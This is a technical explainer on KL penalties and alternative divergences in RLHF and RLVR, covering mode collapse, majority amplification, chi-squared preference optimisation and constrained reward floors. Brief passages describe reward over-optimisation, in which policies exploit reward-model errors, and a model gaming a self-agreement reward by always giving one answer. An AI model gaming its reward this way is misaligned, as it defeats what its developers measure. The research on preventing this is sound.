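If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy makes the one with the higher reward exp(gap/β) times as likely as the other, where "gap" is the difference in reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of only 0.1 makes the better response about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely. In the three-response example, where B and C each earn 0.2 more than A, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this factor from 7.4 to about 490 million. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same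 score, so as β falls, one response eventually gets nearly all the probability, even if the runner-up is almost as good.

When two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero and β drops out, which is why B stayed three times as likely as C at every β. Equal rewards are typical of RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. If the reference policy uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, though strictly the optimum preserves an imbalance already present in the reference policy.

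If the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, β decides which matters more. Two responses are equally likely when

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]

The policy gives A and C equal probability at β ≈ 0.11. Above that value it gives more probability to A, which is more likely under the reference policy, and below that value it gives more to C, which has the higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation where it predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the more likely response did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

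They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model already favoured. The formula does not predict this result, because when both answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy should keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that settles on 2 even reverses the original preference. Something in the training process must therefore concentrate the policy more than the optimum does.

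### Why a forward-KL penalty does not guarantee coverage

The usual KL penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), and the forward KL is KL(π_ref || π). A language model can represent many peaks at once, so minimising either divergence from a target distribution can reproduce the target exactly. The diversity of the result then depends on the target. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", which suggests that switching to forward KL would protect diversity, but these terms come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. When a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, because this direction heavily penalises probability where the target has almost none. Minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks.

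With a forward-KL penalty, the target is the policy β π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)) from the previous section. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio, so B remains three times as likely as C. As β shrinks, responses with lower rewards lose probability more slowly than under a reverse-KL penalty. At small β, A's probability is roughly proportional to β, so it falls from 3% at β = 0.01 to about 0.3% at β = 0.001. Even so, a weak penalty leaves almost all the probability on the responses with the highest reward.

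GX-Chen and colleagues also proved that maximising reward minus a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. The penalty therefore need not produce the mass-covering behaviour of forward-KL minimisation. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, training with a plain forward-KL penalty gave less varied answers than training with their remedy, which adjusts the rewards.

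### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the same formula to people who disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′. Let d = r(y) − r(y′) be the difference between the scores. The average Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

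Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p. The reward model therefore learns a gap of d = log[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds in favour of y. Putting this gap into the ratio formula gives

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) p^(1/β), and π*(y′) to π_ref(y′)(1 − p)^(1/β). The optimal policy raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. With 80% support the odds are 4 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the majority answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority answer at other levels of support, again assuming equal reference probabilities.

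| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. The policy reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1.

A KL budget has the same weakness. If the reference gives both answers equally often, a policy that always gives the majority answer has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, so any larger budget allows it to drop the minority answer. Keeping the majority answer at 80% would take a budget of 0.19 nats on that prompt, far below the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. Because the optimum uses the whole budget, the policy would give the majority answer 80% of the time even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

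*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, the exponent at β = 0.1 has the same effect as ten independent sources each supplying the same evidence, namely the raters' odds. That makes sense when the raters are trying to identify one correct answer, because repeated evidence should lead to near-certainty, but less sense when they want different things.

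The result depends on how disagreement among raters is converted into reward. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the share of raters on each side, so an 80% majority that mildly prefers an answer produces the same reward gap as one that strongly prefers it. The derivation also assumes that the prompt does not reveal which group the user belongs to.

It also assumes that the reward model fits the shares exactly and keeps its original scale. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so two projects can use the same β and amplify majorities by very different amounts. Finally, it assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice training often stops short, so 99.9999% is a theoretical limit.

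When there are more than two possible responses, Slocum and colleagues replace p with the share of people who rank a response first. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the reference model gives all four equal probability and β = 0.1, the one with 20% support would appear in only about 0.004% of responses.

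This extension needs a stronger assumption, the Plackett-Luce model, which derives every pairwise comparison from the first-choice shares. It predicts that 73% of people prefer the leading option to the runner-up, since 55/(55 + 20) = 0.73. But if everyone who chose the third or fourth option preferred the runner-up to the leader, only 55% of people would prefer the leader, and the reward gap estimated from comparisons between the two would be 0.2 instead of 1.0.

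### Does the KL term cause collapse or prevent it?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term because it combines two functions under one weight. The divergence can be split as follows:

KL(π || π_ref) = −E[log π_ref(y)] − H(π)

Here H(π) = −E[log π(y)] is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when probability is more evenly spread. Penalising the divergence therefore rewards both responses that the reference policy finds likely and a wide spread of responses. The entropy needs a weight of 1 to reproduce the raters' split. A developer who sets β to 0.1 so that the reward can outweigh the reference policy also reduces the weight on entropy to 0.1. Soft Preference Learning, a proposed remedy, gives separate weights to the entropy and to the likelihood under the reference policy.

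Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the KL term carries over any bias in the reference policy, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but the reference policy recommends apples 80% of the time. At β = 1 the optimal policy recommends apples about 90% of the time, because it multiplies the reference policy's odds by the odds in human preferences. In extreme cases the policy almost entirely ignores minority preferences, which they call preference collapse.

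Removing the KL term would favour the majority answer even more. Xiao and colleagues show that if 51% of people prefer one answer and training maximises reward with no regularisation, the policy gives that answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites their work but links preference collapse to the absence of KL regularisation. Both accounts fit the formula, because a KL term leaves the minority answer more probability than no regularisation would, but at the usual values of β still far less than the minority's share of the population.

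#### Non-zero probability

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a generator to insert errors into mathematical reasoning while a second model learns to detect them. They want the generator to keep producing varied errors, and they argue that the KL term prevents collapse because the optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference policy does.

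The KL-constrained optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce, since the exponential factor is never zero, but that probability can be too small to matter. With 80% support for the majority and β = 0.1, a user would have to sample about a million responses to see the minority answer once.

#### Diversity at a cost in accuracy

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) makes a stronger case for the KL term. It models planning as finding a route through a network, with a reward of 1 for any valid route. It proves that without a KL term, the policy's average distance from a uniform distribution over valid steps never shrinks, even after every sampled route is correct.

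Random drift causes this. Each update raises the probability of the route the model has just sampled. When all routes earn the same reward, these updates cancel on average, but each one still changes the probabilities. If the split starts even, a chance move in either direction makes it less even, and without a KL term nothing restores the balance.

Wang and colleagues trained a small one-layer model to produce routes through a network of 100 points. They measured diversity by counting the distinct correct routes among 100 samples for the same start and destination. Without a KL term, training accuracy reached 100%, but the model eventually produced only one route for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs declined as diversity disappeared. With a KL term, the model kept many routes, but its training accuracy levelled off below 100%. A larger β preserved more routes and lowered training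 accuracy further.

The KL term preserves only the diversity that the reference model already has. If the reference rarely takes a valid step, the penalty keeps that step from disappearing but also from becoming common. The drift may be weaker in current training than in this analysis, which uses the raw reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it makes no reward-driven update when every response in a group is correct.

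#### Expected reward as the driving force

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute collapse to maximising expected reward. They study an idealised learner that follows the exact gradient and has one adjustable score per response. If pᵢ is the probability of response i, and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average, then

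d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each response's advantage is multiplied by the response's probability, because the policy trains more often on responses it samples more often. Common responses therefore gain probability relative to equally good but rarer ones.

In the three-response example, B and C have the same positive advantage as long as A keeps some probability. B starts three times as likely as C, so it gets a push three times as large. If we solve the equation without a KL term, B is about 8 times as likely as C by the time A has fallen to 10%, and about 24 times as likely when A reaches 1%. The KL-regularised optimum would keep the ratio at 3 throughout.

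This effect could explain why the runs with 1s and 2s collapsed further than their optimum. If chance favours one number early on, while the model is still making formatting errors, later updates can make that number even more likely. Sinha and colleagues found a similar overshoot on a grid where 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. Picking paths at random would reach the first goal 83% of the time, but a policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached it almost every time.

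Sinha and colleagues derive their equation from an objective with no KL term. Adding one pulls the policy back towards the reference ratio, so their claim that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation is too strong. The equation also does not predict collapse when every response earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. In the three-response example, the ratio of B to C keeps growing, but more and more slowly as A disappears. Elsewhere in the paper, Sinha and colleagues make the more defensible claim that KL regularisation opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it.

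Their experiments suggest that an ordinary KL term can be too weak. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems that each have a known set of valid solutions. After GRPO with a KL term, the model found 16%, 32% and 10% of the solutions on three tasks. When they kept the KL term but divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. Both sets of figures come from trained models, so they don't show how much diversity GRPO removed from the original model.

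#### Which kinds of collapse are expensive

The KL penalty works better against some kinds of collapse than others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies RLVR without an answer key, where a response earns a reward if it matches the majority of the model's own answers. A model can exploit this by giving the same answer every time. The paper's method removes the reward signal and the KL penalty from the final answer, so the model can learn to agree with itself only by changing its reasoning. The paper proves that if collapsed reasoning differs from the reference at a fixed share of positions, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

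Choosing a side incurs a much smaller KL penalty than producing garbled text. Suppose the reference policy argues for a proposal in half its essays and against it in the other half. A policy that always argues for the proposal, but otherwise writes exactly as the reference does, has a divergence of 0.69 nats regardless of the essay's length. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07 units of reward, while 80% support for that side creates a reward gap of 1.39. The KL term is therefore much better at preventing garbled text than at protecting a minority opinion.

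### Real disagreement and rater noise

Whether amplifying the majority does harm depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose a question has one correct answer and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. A policy that copied the raters' split would be wrong in 20% of its responses, so always giving the majority answer is better. But if the question is a matter of taste and 20% of people prefer the other answer, a policy that always gives the majority answer never gives those people what they want. Both cases produce the same 80/20 split in the preference data, so the reward model can't distinguish them.

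Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and note that researchers think much of this disagreement is noise. They suggest this noise is one reason why quality fell when they pushed their method too far towards proportional representation. The 37% figure needs caution, because Xiao and colleagues attribute it to Ouyang and colleagues, whose labellers disagreed about 27% of the time.

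A disagreement rate alone cannot show whether raters make mistakes or have different preferences. If two random raters disagree 37% of the time and every comparison has the same split, then about 76% of choices go to one response and 24% to the other. That split could arise because everyone has the same preference but makes mistakes about a quarter of the time, or because about a quarter of raters consistently prefer the other response. Asking the same raters again would help distinguish these cases, because they would contradict their earlier choices 37% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

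Xiao and colleagues list several sources of disagreement, including social background, personal bias, ambiguous wording and missing context. They want the policy to match the raters' split only on questions with no single correct answer. Differences in background may produce lasting disagreement on such questions. But when raters disagree because the prompt is ambiguous, a clarifying question may serve users better than a random choice between interpretations.

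Some variety is worth keeping even when nobody feels strongly about it. Slocum and colleagues say that, given two synonyms, the optimal policy would use one of them nearly all the time. Their formula implies this only if raters prefer one word at least slightly. If raters are split exactly evenly, the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two words, but at β = 0.01 a 55% to 45% preference is enough to make the less preferred word almost vanish.

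In problem-solving, the same effect can make a model rarely try the method that a problem requires. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will work. If the reference policy uses both methods equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses coordinates in 1.7% of its attempts. The chance of it trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts is 16%, compared with more than 99% for a policy that kept the original 40% share.

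## Replacing KL with other measures of distance

A KL penalty increases only slightly when training turns a very rare response into a common one. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the trained policy gives it 0.1. That response adds 0.1 × log(0.1/10⁻⁶), or about 1.15 nats, to the KL divergence, well within the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. Yet the reward model's training data probably doesn't include that response. Even if a developer drew 100,000 pairs of responses to this one prompt from the reference policy, the response would have only an 18% chance of appearing.

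The χ² (chi-squared) divergence reacts far more strongly. It is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, and it rises and falls with the expected probability ratio:

C(π) = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = 1 + 2χ²(π || π_ref)

The rare response adds 0.1 × 100,000, or 10,000, to this expectation.

### Coverage and pessimism

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses C(π) to measure coverage, which is how well data from the reference policy represent another policy's responses. A low value means good coverage.

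Coverage limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the trained policy's responses is at most ε√C. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the policy's estimated reward is off by at most 0.2. With C = 10,000 the limit is 10, and the error can reach that limit in the example. If the reward model is off by 100 on the rare response and right about everything else, then ε = 0.1, and the estimated reward is off by 10 for a policy that gives this response 10% of the time.

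A pessimistic algorithm lowers a policy's estimated reward more when the estimate is more uncertain. Subtracting a multiple of the χ² divergence does this, because the divergence grows with the possible error in the estimate. The KL divergence doesn't work for this purpose, because it can stay near 1 nat while the possible error becomes very large.

### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues built this penalty into DPO. A pure χ² penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the formula that DPO relies on, so they penalise the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. At the optimum, the reward equals βφ(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where

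φ(z) = z + log z

χ²-preference optimisation replaces log z in DPO's loss with z + log z, where z is the probability the policy gives a response divided by the probability the reference model gives it. It also clips very large reward differences.

The extra term lowers the limit on how much fine-tuning can raise a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-constrained optimum can multiply that probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the new optimum can multiply it by only about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these factors are about 485 million and 21.

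In an example adapted from the paper, a prompt has four possible responses, two of them so rare that about 14% of datasets of 1,000 comparisons contain neither. Such a dataset can't show which rare response is good, so a reward model fitted to it may rank them in the wrong order. The last two columns give the optimal policies for that mistaken reward model at β = 0.05.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | KL penalty | χ² and KL penalty |
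|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0 | 0.03% |

The true expected reward is 0.25 before training. It falls to 0.02 with the KL penalty and rises to 0.50 with the combined penalty, although training uses the same wrong reward model in both cases.

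Raising β to 0.15 would also fix the KL policy in this small case, bringing its true reward to 0.47. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second prompt on which a large β keeps the policy too close to the reference model, and proved that no single β then works well for DPO. With n comparisons, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while their method's shrinks like 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

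#### The guarantee

The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With high probability, and leaving out constants that depend on the size of the rewards and of the model class, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of π* by at most about

√(C(π*)/n) + β C(π*) + 1/(βn)

The middle term is the performance lost to too much caution, and the last is the performance lost to over-optimisation. With the best β, the bound is proportional to √(C(π*)/n). The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the model can represent many badly covered ones. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the model can represent.

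The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct and that both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy. It also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy for the true reward and that the rewards implied by the loss stay within a fixed range. The omitted constant grows as e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when rewards span 5 units, so the bound describes how the error shrinks but can't be used to predict its size. The best β also depends on the coverage of π*, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data.

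The Bradley-Terry assumption matters when users disagree. If groups rank three responses differently, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single reward function can reproduce that cycle. Huang and colleagues proved that if preferences can take any form, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. Their iterative version of the method has a guarantee in this setting, but the data must cover, for each rival policy, a policy that does well against it.

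#### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and asked GPT-4o to compare its outputs with baseline summaries. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χ²-preference optimisation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
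| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods are too close to tell apart at their best settings, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The new loss does much better when β is too small or training runs too long. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because the new loss adds a χ² term to the KL term at the same β, and its policies stayed closer to the starting model. The experiment supports the claim that the method tolerates bad settings, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

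### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, proposed a simpler remedy. They add an ordinary supervised loss to DPO:

DPO loss − η E[log π(y | x)]

Here η is a weight, and the average runs over responses that the data cover well, such as the preferred responses in the dataset.

They illustrate the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, which ranks the best response above the middle one. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the middle response has zero probability, however the policy divides probability between the other two, so a policy that gives the worst response half the time also minimises the loss. The supervised term rules out such policies by pushing the best response's probability to 1.

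The theoretical argument starts from a pessimistic game in which the developer looks for the policy that does best against an adversary. The adversary picks a reward model that fits the comparisons but gives the policy little advantage over a baseline. Liu and colleagues proved that the solution has a coverage guarantee. They then reversed the order so that the adversary moves first. The known formula for the KL-constrained optimum turns this reversed game into the loss above.

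Reversing the order is valid only under certain conditions. The proof requires the set of candidate reward models to be convex, so that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set, and they prove that the guarantee can fail without convexity.

The four-response example shows why. Suppose the only candidates are the correct reward model and the one that swaps the two rare responses. Both fit the data equally well, and the supervised term can't separate them because the rare responses are equally likely under the reference policy. Training may therefore select the wrong model and produce the bad policy in the KL column. If the average of the two models were also a candidate, the adversary would choose it, since it gives neither rare response a special reward. The policy would then produce the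 familiar response more than 99% of the time.

The supervised loss can still be useful, even though this counterexample refutes the general guarantee. Real networks can represent far more than two reward functions, and some may be close to the average. Liu and colleagues also report that their loss beat DPO on two chat-quality benchmarks when they trained Zephyr-series models.

### Restricting the policy to supported responses

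Limiting the policy's distance from the reference model also restricts changes that the reward model could score reliably. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead try to keep the policy within the region covered by the reward model's training data, without limiting how far it moves there.

Their reward model has two outputs. One scores responses as usual, and the other learns to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. A token counts as supported if this prediction gives it a positive probability. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so in practice the probability must exceed a small cut-off.

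The method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, changes PPO's value function, which estimates the reward still to come from a partly written response. Training sets this estimate to the lowest possible value after an unsupported token and uses the ordinary estimate after a supported one. In theory, the policy then improves steadily until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

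Dai and colleagues tested the idea with a gold model of 8 billion parameters, proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion, and a policy of 7 billion. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common during training, so other changes in the policy may explain some of the gap.

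With all three proxies, gold reward kept rising under the new method and ended higher than under the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and groups of reward models. It also avoided over-optimisation at KL divergences where the gold reward of policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to fall. This supports the earlier warning that the same KL budget can be too loose for one method and too strict for another.

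The method relies on the reward model being right about supported responses. It would not correct a reward model that had learned from its training data to prefer long answers, because long answers are supported. Dai and colleagues add that a new kind of prompt may have no supported responses.

### f-divergences in DPO

Research on diversity has tried a wider family of distances, the f-divergences. Each takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the reference policy's responses:

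D_f(π || π_ref) = E_ref[f(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

The function f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, −log u gives the forward KL, and ½(u − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to many of these distances. They showed that the reward at the optimum equals βf′(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, where f′ is the derivative of f. This holds if f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. χ²-preference optimisation is a later special case.

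They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. In the table, accuracy measures agreement with human preferences, and distinct-2 measures how varied the wording is, as the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
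| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| between reverse and forward KL (α = 0.5) | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied wording, but its accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Its policy may be more diverse mainly because it learned less from the comparisons. Showing that one distance preserves more diversity than another would require testing them at equal accuracy.

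The formula also limits what changing the distance can achieve. Under all of these distances, as under reverse KL, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for responses with the same reward. In RLVR, the optimal policies therefore differ only in how much probability they leave on wrong answers. If one distance gives more varied correct answers in practice, the cause must be the training process or how the penalty treats different prompts.

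*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) uses f-divergences as the training objective, to push the distributions of good and bad responses apart, rather than as a limit on distance from the starting model.

### Retaining solved problems in RLVR

RLVR often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the drop in pass@k with a penalty that applies only to problems the model can already solve.

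Before training, they sample eight responses to every prompt. A prompt counts as mastered if at least six are correct for a Llama model, or seven for Qwen models. On the remaining prompts, the policy learns from the reward with no penalty. On mastered prompts, a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty replaces the reward and keeps the policy close to the starting model, using correct responses stored in advance. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers, much like the loss that Liu and colleagues added to DPO.

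The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. The table shows pass@16 and the accuracy of a single answer generated by taking the most likely token at each step. The Bird benchmark matches the training data, while Spider tests the model on other databases.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
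| none | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| forward KL, mastered prompts | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen-Shannon, mastered prompts | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Both new penalties beat GRPO on every measure, but neither reached the original model's pass@16. Forward KL beat reverse KL on Spider but only matched it on Bird. The difference was larger on mathematics, which the database training did not cover. Average pass@k on mathematics, with k between 8 and 64, was 60.4% before that training. It fell to 52.4% after GRPO and 48.5% with reverse KL, but was 61.0% with forward KL and 60.2% with Jensen-Shannon.

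The direction of the divergence is only one possible reason, because rehearsing stored correct answers could prevent forgetting by itself. A series of penalties between reverse and forward KL gives better evidence that direction matters. As the penalty moved towards forward KL, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 83.6%, and it reached 85.7% with forward KL. The trend on Bird was similar but smaller, from 69.1% to 71.6%. But the same penalty weight may not restrict the policy equally under each distance.

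When Li and colleagues used every prompt for both the reward and the Jensen-Shannon penalty, pass@16 on Bird reached 76.6%, above the original model's score, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. They recommend treating a prompt as mastered only if all eight responses are correct. Only 8% of the training prompts met that rule, and using it gave 61.4% accuracy with one answer and 73.5% at pass@16.

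In mathematics, the Jensen-Shannon penalty gave a higher average pass@k than GRPO for both models, but only Qwen ended above its score before training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.4% before training, 67.7% after GRPO and 70.7% with the penalty. Llama scored 55.1%, 51.8% and 54.2% respectively. Because pass@k also depends on ability, the higher scores with the penalty do not show that the models used more methods on each problem.

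### Matching a target based on reward

Distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO) compares the policy with a target based on rewards instead of with a reference policy. In *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), training samples eight responses to a prompt and gives each a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is 1/15. A response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gets a target share about 4.5 times as large, and responses with equal rewards get equal shares. DMPO then adds the squared difference between the policy's relative preference for each response and its target share to GRPO's loss.

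This could correct an imbalance that a penalty based on the reference policy would preserve. But the target treats each sampled response separately, so if all eight are equally good and seven use the same method, that method still gets seven-eighths of the target. A method that never appears in the samples gets nothing.

The paper presents the loss as an approximation to forward KL and states that a perfect match would make the policy sample responses in proportion to exp(reward/α). This does not follow, because the policy's relative preferences are calculated from the average log probability per token rather than the total. For one 400-token response to have 4.5 times the share of another, its log probability must be higher by 1.5 nats per token, or 600 nats in total. The policy would then be e⁶⁰⁰ times as likely to sample it, which is almost complete collapse.

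The main tests used optimisation puzzles with many valid solutions of different quality, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Quality was measured relative to a conventional algorithm's solution, and invalid answers scored zero. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads images achieved an average quality of 43.1% with DMPO, compared with 38.4% with GRPO, and its share of valid answers was 61.9%, compared with 55.7%. On six mathematics benchmarks, a separate 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% accuracy with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO.

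Another test on the puzzles varied the number of attempts. The chance of at least one valid answer rose from 57.7% with one attempt to 97.9% with 16 under DMPO, and from 54.7% to 96.0% under GRPO. Quality with 16 attempts was 58.3% for DMPO and 51.9% for GRPO. Li, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that DMPO produces more varied solutions. But DMPO was already ahead with one attempt, so better answers may explain much of the gap, and the test did not count distinct solutions. The DMPO policy also had lower entropy than the GRPO policy, which the researchers interpret as confident reasoning rather than a loss of variety.

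### Why resistance to over-optimisation need not preserve diversity

Over-optimisation often begins when a rare response becomes common, and a policy loses diversity when it makes common responses rare. The distances in this section measure these two changes very differently. In the table's first case, a response's probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 and the probabilities of the others shrink in proportion. In the second, the policy stops producing one of two equally common responses.

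| Distance | Rare response becomes common | Common response disappears |
|---|---|---|
| reverse KL | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| χ² | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| forward KL | 0.11 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.04 | 0.22 |

χ² strongly resists the first change but not the second. Forward KL does the opposite, and could let an error in the reward model make a rare response common. Jensen-Shannon puts only a small limit on either change, which suggests that rehearsal on mastered prompts contributed much of its benefit in the RLVR experiments.

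Minority views are usually well covered, so pessimism about rare responses does little to protect them. In the earlier example with 80% support for the majority answer and β = 0.1, adding the χ² penalty raises the minority answer's share of responses from about one in a million to about seven in a million. A forward-KL penalty raises it to 3.5%, but this share is still well below the 20% of raters who prefer that answer, and it shrinks towards zero as β falls.

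## Ceilings and floors on reward scores, enforced by Lagrange multipliers

A limit on distance from the starting model controls quality only indirectly, but developers can also limit reward scores. A ceiling keeps a score within the range where the reward model still reflects quality. A floor sets a minimum score for one trait, such as safety, while training maximises the score for another. With either limit, training adjusts the weight on the limit, called a Lagrange multiplier, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

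### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the same text with that token added.

A constrained Markov decision process adds further reward functions r₁, …, r_N and a threshold θᵢ for each. If vᵢ(π) is the expected total of rᵢ under policy π, the problem is to

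maximise v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every i

These constraints are floors, and reversing the inequality in one makes it a ceiling. Reward models normally score whole responses, so vᵢ(π) is the average score of the policy's responses.

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraints, with one multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint:

L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + Σᵢ μᵢ (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ)

The policy maximises L and the multipliers minimise it. If a score is below its floor, the term in brackets is negative, and raising μᵢ lowers L without limit. If the score is above its floor, L is lowest at μᵢ = 0, which makes the constraint's term zero. The best policy therefore maximises v₀ among the policies that meet every floor.

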